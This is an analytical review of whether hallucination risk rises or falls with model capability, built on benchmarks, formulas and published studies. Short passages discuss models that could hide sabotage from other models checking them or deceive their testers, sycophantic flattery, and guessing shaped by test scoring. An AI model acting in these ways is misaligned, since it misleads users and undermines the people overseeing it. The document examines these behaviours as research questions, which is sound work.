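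More knowledge alone can't eliminate wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions are unanswerable, so no model will ever answer every question correctly, whatever its size or reasoning ability. A model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Greater capability therefore reliably reduces hallucination only if the model also gets better at recognising what it doesn't know. Even a small model can do this, as the Māori example showed.

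Using models to check one another is less effective when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the second checker won't catch it either. Deception makes the problem worse, since a model capable enough to find another's sabotage may also be capable enough to hide its own. Redwood Research therefore discusses tests that would help developers decide which weaker models they can trust.

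Help from AI may matter most for opacity, because a model contains far too much for people to examine by hand. Amodei says Anthropic already uses an AI system to analyse the features its researchers find and record the features' meaning in human terms. He therefore grants that capability can speed up interpretability, though he thinks interpretability may not keep pace with capability.

If newer models hallucinated as often as older ones on the same questions, with the same access to search, that would be evidence against this view. A fall in total errors would not establish it, because the remaining errors could be the ones that people and other models are worst at catching. Its supporters also say little about severity. They can ignore severity if errors become rare enough, but how rare is enough depends on how much harm each error does.

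### Capability and reliability are separate properties

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, according to a summary of their best-known essay by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They accept that capabilities are rising quickly but deny that reliability comes with them. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan apply this view to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as buying things or handling customers. They call an agent reliable if it performs consistently when it repeats a task, copes with imperfect conditions, signals when it is unsure, and fails in ways people can fix.

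Two agents that handle refunds might each get 90% of cases right, but one always fails on payments in foreign currency and the other fails at random. A shop can send every foreign payment to a human clerk and let the first agent handle the rest. With the second, it has to check every refund or accept the losses. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often an agent fails, from reliability, which concerns what its failures are like. In the formula, accuracy determines the error rate, while reliability mostly affects the share of errors that escape detection and how much harm they do.

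On this view, developers have little reason to make models more consistent or better at signaling uncertainty, because the usual benchmark reports an average success rate from a single run. Rabanser and colleagues compare such testing to driving a car once in perfect weather and declaring it safe. Narayanan makes a related point in slides for the World Bank, noting that AI can pass the bar exam but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

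The outcome also depends on how people use the model. A programmer who reads an assistant's suggestions will catch many of its mistakes, so the assistant can be fairly unreliable and still useful. The same model could be far too dangerous as an agent running an industrial plant unattended, because nobody would be checking its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set reliability thresholds before they let agents work unattended, much as aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it enters service.

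In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email may look like any other urgent message from work, and a model asked to write it has no access to what is behind the link. So nobody can tell from the model alone whether its output will do harm.

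The example is about deliberate misuse and applies only partly to hallucination. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument and agree that studying models makes sense there. An invented court case is false no matter who reads it, but any harm depends on whether the reader checks it. A reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

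Kapoor also disputes how much opacity matters. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* reports that, in response to Amodei's essay, he warned against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. In his view, a system should be judged by how reliably it performs under real conditions. For example, a hospital could learn a good deal about a dosing model's errors without looking inside it by running it on thousands of past cases with known correct doses.

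Testing works well for honest errors, which should turn up in a test about as often as in similar real cases, but it works badly for deception. Amodei notes that watching a model's behavior is an unreliable way to look for deceit, because a deceitful model would try to hide it, and he compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He and Kapoor disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Kapoor has the stronger case on hallucinated doses, provided the test patients resemble the real ones, while Amodei has the stronger case on models that might deceive their testers.

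Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. But they think agents working unattended in high-stakes settings would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt current methods will get there. An agent that does 1,000 jobs a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and about once every hundred days at 99.999%.

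They also accept that reliability could improve quickly even if it lags behind capability. In their tests of 14 models, reliability improved only modestly over 18 months, but extending that trend in a straight line would still bring agents to 100% reliability within three years. They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If they are right, the straight line badly understates the work remaining.

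This position's weakness is that it can fit almost any result. Its supporters can blame incentives when harm rises and credit better training when it falls. To be testable, it has to predict that models of similar capability will differ widely in reliability when developers train them differently. OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA are one example, with similar accuracy but very different error rates. But they are only one pair, and they differ in more than how often they abstain.

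The position would be hard to defend if ordinary gains in capability brought equal gains in reliability without any special effort. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether they do, and grant that larger models are already better calibrated and more robust, though sometimes less consistent. One can also accept the gap between capability and reliability without sharing the rest of Kapoor and Narayanan's outlook. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the two differ, yet suggests that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology.

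### Where the positions part

The table sets out what each position implies for the four factors as models become more capable.

| Position | Exposure (N) | Error rate (p) | Share that escape (u) | Severity (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks outrun capability | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Capability reduces the risks | Rises | Falls steeply | Falls as models check models | Seldom discussed |
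| Separate properties | Depends on deployment | Depends on training | Depends on review and on how predictable errors are | Depends on deployment |

Hardly anyone expects people to use AI less, so the dispute is mainly about the other three columns. It depends on six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Do more capable models state fewer falsehoods? Huang's view requires a steep fall. Kapoor and Narayanan's allows one, but only where training rewards a model for admitting ignorance.

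2. Do errors build up in long answers? A model can make fewer errors per sentence and more per answer if it writes much more, and people ask abler models for longer work.

3. Do AI agents become reliable as fast as they become able? If they do, the distinction between the two properties loses most of its practical importance.

4. Do more capable models become harder to understand? Amodei and Redwood Research fear so, though Amodei also expects AI to help with the work. Kapoor thinks that for many purposes it matters less than how the model performs.

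5. Do explanations help people catch the errors that remain? A good explanation could expose a mistake, and a merely plausible one could persuade a doctor not to look for it.

6. Are failures in high-stakes use becoming more severe? Because the share of errors that escape can't go above 100%, a lasting rise in harm per use would have to come from severity if error rates keep falling. Accident lists like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's can't settle this without a count of how often people used the systems, and they would miss Carlini's three-dollar losses altogether.

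## Do more capable models state fewer falsehoods?

More capable models answer more questions correctly, but whether they guess at the rest depends largely on what their developers rewarded in training. To show whether hallucination is falling, a test therefore has to measure both accuracy and guessing, and many tests measure only accuracy.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof compares writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random but plausible errors, and a model has to mark each one valid or invalid. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above a set threshold count as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that

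share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when judging − two corrections

The first correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as a question about someone's birthday does. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, which initial training tends to ensure. If the training text gives no clue to a group of people's birthdays, the model will misjudge whether a date is correct half the time. Doubling that rate gives 1, so nearly every birthday it writes for those people will be wrong.

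The proof also gives a way to estimate how common such errors will be. It builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after initial training.

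Greater capability reduces some errors far more than others. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern that a better model could use, so it has to memorise them. A larger model can memorise more, but only from its training text, where some people's birthdays will appear once or never.

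Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that used a database of answered questions and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their lower bound on error rates applies to models straight after initial training, and developers could use later training to teach models to abstain. They argue that developers often teach models to guess instead because of the tests they use.

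### What tests reward

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for any other response. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. If two models have the same knowledge but only one answers "I don't know" when unsure, the other will score higher on nearly every such test. Developers who train for high scores will therefore tend to produce models that state guesses as fact.

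Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 and should abstain. Ordinary grading is the special case where t is zero and a wrong answer costs nothing.

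Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, including programming tests, to adopt these penalties. If only specialised hallucination tests use them, a model that abstains sensibly will do well on those tests but rank lower on the influential leaderboards.

The penalty sets the confidence level below which a model should abstain, but the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Later training can make those estimates less accurate. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

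Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) already use a milder scheme in *KGHaluBench*. They pick a random subject from a large database of linked facts and ask the model for a short overview that includes three specific facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct fact earns a point, an overview that doesn't match the subject earns nothing, and an abstention earns one point. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only if the model gets more than one of the three facts right. They also adjust the accuracy score for difficulty, because a model that happened to get mostly famous subjects would otherwise look more knowledgeable than it is.

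### How the denominator changes the ranking

Suppose two models, X and Y, get the same 100 questions. Model X gives more correct answers than Model Y, but also more wrong ones, because it rarely abstains.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 32 | 24 |
| Abstained | 8 | 56 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 32% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 35% | 55% |
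| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 30% |

Model X has a higher error rate per question than the other model, but a lower one per answer. The formula for expected harm uses the rate per question because it counts errors per use. A doctor who already has an answer needs the rate per answer, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. The last row shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer.

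That last rate can rise even when a model learns more and states no new falsehoods. If Model X learned the answers to the eight questions it skips, it would get 68 right and 32 wrong, and the rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

The ranking also depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Model X scores higher as long as the penalty is below 5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 83%, and Model Y scores higher beyond that. At 3 points, X scores −36 and Y scores −52. A model that always abstained would score zero and beat both, which is the right result if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Real models might do better if the instructions stated the penalty, since they could then abstain more.

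### What models know from memory

The company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall, in November 2025. Its questions cover business, health, law, software engineering and other fields. The benchmark's hallucination rate uses the last denominator in the table above, and its net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions.

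*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports 39% accuracy for both GPT-5 and Grok 4, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had a net score of 13. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results from a revised set of questions introduced in October 2026. These rates and scores are enough to estimate how many answers were right and wrong.

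| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 53 | 40 | 7 | over 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

In about a year, wrong answers from leading models fell from 40 or 50 per 100 questions to 22 in one case and 5 in another. They fell even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to be useful, a change it says lowered most models' scores. On this test, leading models state far fewer falsehoods than their predecessors did, as people who expect capability to reduce the risks would predict.

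Knowledge alone doesn't explain the fall. Gemini 3 Pro got 14 more questions right than Grok 4 but about as many wrong, because its extra right answers replaced abstentions and partial answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers, so a ranking by accuracy alone would put the less reliable model first. Kapoor and Narayanan's position depends on pairs like this, with fairly similar knowledge but very different reliability.

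The table also shows that a hallucination rate can be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher rate than Grok 4, although it gives little more than half as many wrong answers. This is because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Claude Fable 5.1 has far fewer of those questions.

At the launch and in three sets of results from 2026, the most accurate model was never the one with the lowest hallucination rate. At the launch, Grok 4 was the most accurate, while Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis's first 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. In its later results, Claude Fable 5 had 65% accuracy, while MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, because it almost never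 guessed. In the October results, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

A model's size seems to affect its knowledge more than its tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok 4's accuracy may come from its size, which Elon Musk put at three trillion parameters. But *AA-Omniscience* puts Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest of its family, in the same group as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, because both have limited knowledge and low hallucination rates. The paper suggests using such models with search tools, since a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer.

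The incentives have also begun to change. According to a breakdown by Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 10.3 of those 15 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. If all 15 were for accuracy, Fable would lead by 10.2 to 8.8, so even a modest weight on avoiding hallucination reverses their order on this part of the index. The other 85% of the index comes from other tests.

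### What search corrects

People usually ask models open questions, follow up on the answers, and often let the model search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) imitates this with 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. A second model plays the user and asks the tested model two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A third model retrieves the full text of the sources and checks, for each claim, whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

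The automatic checker is fairly good. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with human judges 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two human judges agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second.

| Average hallucination rate on HalluHard | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
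| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated in law, medicine and research, and the share of answers containing a hallucination in programming, where one invented package or function fails the whole answer. Within each company's range, the larger and newer models hallucinate less, which supports Fan and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models hallucinate less. However, the improvement is modest compared with the growth in use. The rate fell by about a sixth from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, so a 20% increase in the number of claims people asked for would have kept the number of hallucinations about the same.

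Fan and colleagues chose questions that need obscure details, so their rates do not estimate how often models go wrong in everyday use. The choice of questions can affect the rate far more than the choice of model. They note that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented subjects.

Search reduces faulty references much more than it reduces claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that cite a real source without support, calculated by subtracting the faulty references from all hallucinated claims, fell only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but from 45% to 23% for Claude Opus 4.5.

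Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining errors. A model might find the right paper but be unable to read it, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The models also searched differently, with Claude citing more encyclopedias and GPT citing more research papers.

The kind of error affects how many errors people catch, since a misused source takes longer to expose than an invented one. Suppose a reader catches 90% of the false claims with faulty references and 30% of the others (both numbers are invented). Access to search cuts GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate on research questions by 30%, from 75.3% to 52.6%, but it would cut the errors this reader misses by only 8%, from about 36 to 33 per 100 claims. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would cut them by more than half. Search can therefore make a model look much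 more accurate without making it much safer, though this depends on the model.

Search doesn't help in every field either. GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal questions with search than without it, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 on programming questions.

Reasoning before answering has mixed results too. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 25.7% with the most reasoning, although it did worse with a medium amount than with a small one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% whatever the setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one. Longer reasoning also tends to bring longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes.

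### Things that do not exist

Questions about invented things test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, because the only right response is to point out the problem or abstain. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil and gave them to 17 models with between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Some requests were impossible in principle, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many distinct items a stream contains. Others involved something that doesn't exist, usually a package (ready-made code that programmers download).

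| Hallucination rate on requests | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 61% |

Size helped models far more with impossible requests than with requests involving things that don't exist, as the argument of Kalai and colleagues would suggest. Rules about memory and computing time are patterns that a model can learn and apply to a new request, but nothing in the name "dotenv-vault-lite" shows that no such package exists. Of the 17 models, 16 wrote code for it. The largest model invented an installation command, options and a security tip for the package. It also failed on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

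An attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent, and anyone who follows the model's instructions will install it. Dasu and colleagues describe a case in which MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in their study, attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gave the reader a reason not to check it. The package was supposed to clean up text that users submit to a website, a step that protects the site from attack.

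The models seemed to respond more to signs of a problem than to the facts. They caught misspelled package names 86% of the time, but fabricated code for correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time. Phrasing a request as routine work instead of a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. Two-thirds of the hallucinations carried no warning to the user, though stronger models hedged more often. In 1,547 responses to 91 similar requests that were possible, the models wrongly refused only once, so they could probably have refused more of the impossible ones without becoming much less useful.

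All 17 models have openly available parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would have done. The test also measures how accurate the models' answers are before any checking. Dasu and colleagues recommend looking up package names in the official registry, whatever the model's size. A program can do this in a fraction of a second, and it would lower the error rate for packages without making the model more capable.

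In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) extend the test beyond programming. They made more than 60,000 names for nonexistent things, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Polish Amarante municipal election", by recombining parts of real names, and kept only those that never appeared in a huge collection of text. Six widely used models gave information about the invented thing in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Models seem more likely to assume that something exists when the question presupposes it.

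The six models were of similar size but hallucinated at very different rates. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, did so in 7.3% of cases, and Gemma 3, with 12 billion, in 73.3%. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models in all and report that larger models, reasoning models and models specialised in medicine or law often abstain less than smaller general ones. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because models that abstained more on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. Part of their success was therefore general reluctance to answer. Most of the models were also small or dated from 2025 or earlier.

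Obscure real subjects may be harder for models than invented ones. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about fictitious artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the fictitious items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones, probably because the training text contains a little about an obscure work, which gives the model something to guess from. Claude's familiarity signal, which can switch off its tendency to decline to answer, would produce the same pattern. If this holds generally, learning a little about a subject can make a model more likely to state falsehoods about it, until it learns enough to answer correctly.

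Reasoning can make a model more or less likely to abstain from answering. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models abstained less with reasoning.

### Older findings on newer models

Two older results appeared to show hallucination rising with capability. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions and often gave wrong answers instead. In 2025 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a test about people. Both results showed that developers could make a model more capable and less truthful at once, but neither trend has continued in all later models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and the leading models on AA-Omniscience now give more correct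 answers and fewer wrong ones.

Newer models make some errors about as often as older ones. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on small artificial worlds in which the experimenters fix what is true. On its hardest tasks, o3 hallucinated in 15.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8%. The gaps are small, but the other two models did no better than o3, which was about a year older. These tasks were chosen because at least five models did badly on them, so they overrepresent errors that persist as models improve.

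In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, many of them about failings, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with its original size. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

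| Change in the original effect | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The findings about invented references are among those that have expired. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Lawyers continue to file invented citations in court, but the number of such filings does not measure how often a model invents citations. The findings about invented package names and hallucinations on specialised subjects have weakened but not expired. HalluHard and the programming study also found that models do worst on obscure details and plausible names.

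The 50 findings are not a random sample of what models get wrong. Researchers publish failings that are striking at the time, so many have more room to shrink than to grow. Developers also read the papers and can easily see that a famous failing, such as miscounting letters, needs fixing. The 44% therefore probably overstates how quickly less famous faults disappear. Even so, Queen and Zou's results make it hard to argue that hallucination in general is rising, and are a good reason to distrust any claim about current models that depends on tests from 2023 or 2024.

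The three effects that grew are models' preference for their own writing when judging, uneven choices when asked for random numbers, and praise that follows the user's preferences. The first is a problem for using models to check one another, at least where a model judges its own output. Flattery can also produce falsehoods, since a model that praises a bad plan because its author likes it misleads the person least inclined to check.

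Flattery has not grown in every form. Queen and Zou report that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) found that adding "right?" to the end of a statement changed how often models endorsed it by up to 32 percentage points. The added word tended to make older generations agree more and newer ones agree less. The newer behavior is less flattering but not necessarily more truthful, because "right?" has no bearing on whether a statement is true. A model that rejects a correct dose because the doctor asked for confirmation has made the opposite error.

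## Do errors build up more in the long answers of larger models?

A model that makes fewer mistakes on short questions could still give worse long answers if each mistake led to more. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a July preprint, makes the most direct published case that this happens as models grow. It opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable," but its figures support a weaker conclusion. Larger models usually worsen more than small ones over the course of an answer, but they start with so many fewer errors that they usually finish with fewer too.

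### How one false claim can lead to another

Each token depends on the text already written, so a model that wrongly says a chemist was born in Vienna is likely to add a Viennese school. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this effect hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims, but when asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own and GPT-4 87%. Many of the false claims therefore came from the earlier wrong answer rather than a lack of knowledge.

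Chakrabarti tries to follow this process token by token, by comparing a model with a stronger reference model. The preprint calls the reference an "oracle", but it is just a larger language model and can be wrong too. For each token x that could come next, the disagreement between the two is

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

where p_M is the probability the model gives the token and p_O is the probability the reference gives it. Averaged over the tokens the model might pick,

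mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

which is true of any quantity. Chakrabarti calls the mean "bias" and the variance "risk". Bias is how far the model is from the reference on average, and risk is how much that distance depends on which token the model happens to pick.

Suppose a model gives 1942 and 1943 a 50% chance each of being someone's birth year, while the reference gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for 1942 and 1.61 for 1943. The squared bias is 0.26 and the variance is 1.21, so most of the disagreement is risk. The model will write 1942, the year the reference strongly favours, only half the time.

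At the start of a false claim, the model's own uncertainty, the bias and the risk all jump. The model then randomly samples one token, such as "1943". The following words only have to fit with "1943", which makes them easy to predict, so the model's uncertainty falls halfway back to a steady level in less than one token. The risk takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to do the same. For a short stretch, the model is confident while its predictions still disagree with the reference, and Chakrabarti argues that this state leads to the next false claim. In Qwen3-14B, 40% of the tokens between two false claims were in this state, compared with 23% of those between a false claim and a supported one. The difference was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter version and slightly reversed in the 1.7-billion one.

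The signals settle within a few tokens. The risk is then at most 9% above its level before the false claim, while the model's own uncertainty is roughly 10% to 45% above. A disturbance this brief could link neighbouring claims, but it is a doubtful explanation for a decline that continues through a whole answer.

### The 7-fold and 39-fold changes

Chakrabarti tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. The Qwen3 models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The prompts came from three benchmarks: FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (open questions) and WildHallucinations (subjects from real chatbot conversations). A Claude model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against web sources. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to its end.

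The headline result is that the share at the start falls by up to 7 times as models grow, while "degradation" within the answer rises by up to 39 times. Chakrabarti concludes that reliability degrades several times faster than knowledge improves. But the appendix defines degradation as the rise in the unsupported share from start to end, divided by the share at the start. That makes it possible to work out how each model's answers end. For the FActScore biographies, the results are:

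| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at start | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.2 | 5.8% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 92.2% | 25.7 | 38.7% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 69.2% | 26.8 | 63.2% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 35.9% | 20.1 | 127.2% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 45.5% | 31.7 | 229.6% |

The largest model's error rate rises the most over a long answer, but at the end it is still less than half the smallest model's. The largest model's last claims are also more reliable than the 4B model's first claims.

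The smallest model looks stable because its error rate starts close to the maximum. Its unsupported rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by at most 3% of its starting value, whereas the 32B model's could rise by 625%. This ceiling would make the larger model's relative rise look bigger even if errors built up by the same process in both.

The 39-fold figure compares the 32B model with the 1.7B model rather than the smallest, whose rise in errors was not statistically significant. The 32B model's error rate rose by about 6 times as many percentage points over an answer, but it started about 6.5 times lower. "Degradation" is the rise divided by the starting rate, so these two differences multiply to give 39. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the growth in "degradation" therefore comes from counting the larger model's lower starting error rate, which is an improvement, as a deterioration.

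For the same reason, the 7 and the 39 can't be compared as speeds. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate at the start of answers from 50% to 5%, and at the end from 60% to 15%. Its answers are better throughout, but degradation has risen tenfold, from 20% to 200%.

The odds of an unsupported claim make a fairer comparison because odds have no upper limit. Over a FActScore biography, these odds rose 2.3-fold for the 1.7B model and 5.2-fold for the 32B model. On LongFact++ they rose 2.1-fold and 3.1-fold. So larger Qwen3 models do deteriorate more within an answer, but by far less than a factor of 39. The odds also don't always rise more in larger models. On FActScore they rose most for the 4B model, and in the Llama family they rose less for the 8B model than for the 1B model, even though Chakrabarti's degradation figure went up from 35% to 174%.

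The other two benchmarks differ in how much larger models improve at the end of an answer. On LongFact++, the unsupported share at the end falls from 72% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 28% for the largest. On WildHallucinations, it falls only from 92% to 85%, although the share at the start falls from 89% to 45%. The WildHallucinations result is the best evidence for Chakrabarti's argument, because the largest model loses most of its advantage over the smallest by the end of the answer. However, it comes from only 48 subjects, and the 14B model did better than the largest, with an unsupported share of 70% at the end.

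Harm depends on the number of errors in the whole answer. The largest Qwen3 model made more claims per biography than the smallest but fewer errors. The smallest made about 4.5 claims, of which roughly 4.1 were unsupported, while the largest made 7.9, of which about 2.8 were unsupported.

The deterioration could still cause harm if people judge an answer by how it begins. Someone who checks the first few claims from the 0.6B model will find nearly all of them unsupported and dismiss the rest. Most of the 32B model's opening claims will be supported, but nearly half of its closing claims won't be, so a doctor who checked only the opening would miss more unsupported claims than she expected. Chakrabarti did not test how readers behave, so the size of this effect is unknown.

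### What happens after a false claim

Chakrabarti also compared the claims that follow an unsupported claim with those that follow a supported one.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
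| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

The relative risk is the second column of percentages divided by the first. It rises with model size, which is the basis for the claim that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster". But the chance that another unsupported claim follows an unsupported one falls from 80% to 50%. In the smallest model, 74% of claims are unsupported even after a supported one, so its relative risk could not have exceeded 1.35, let alone reached 1.71. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, an unsupported claim raises the chance of another by about 20 percentage points, whatever the model's size.

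The table also doesn't show that one error causes the next. Errors cluster partly because some subjects are harder than others. Chakrabarti allows for this by counting only answers that contain both kinds of claim, which lowers the 8B model's relative risk from 2.85 to 1.71. But even within one answer, a person's career may be well documented and their childhood obscure, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the remaining clustering.

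An intervention gives better evidence of a cause. Chakrabarti ran the reference model alongside the smaller one to find points where the smaller model gave too little probability to the reference model's preferred token. At each point, the intervention changed the smaller model's probabilities for two tokens, reducing the variance of δ while keeping its mean fixed. Across six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%.

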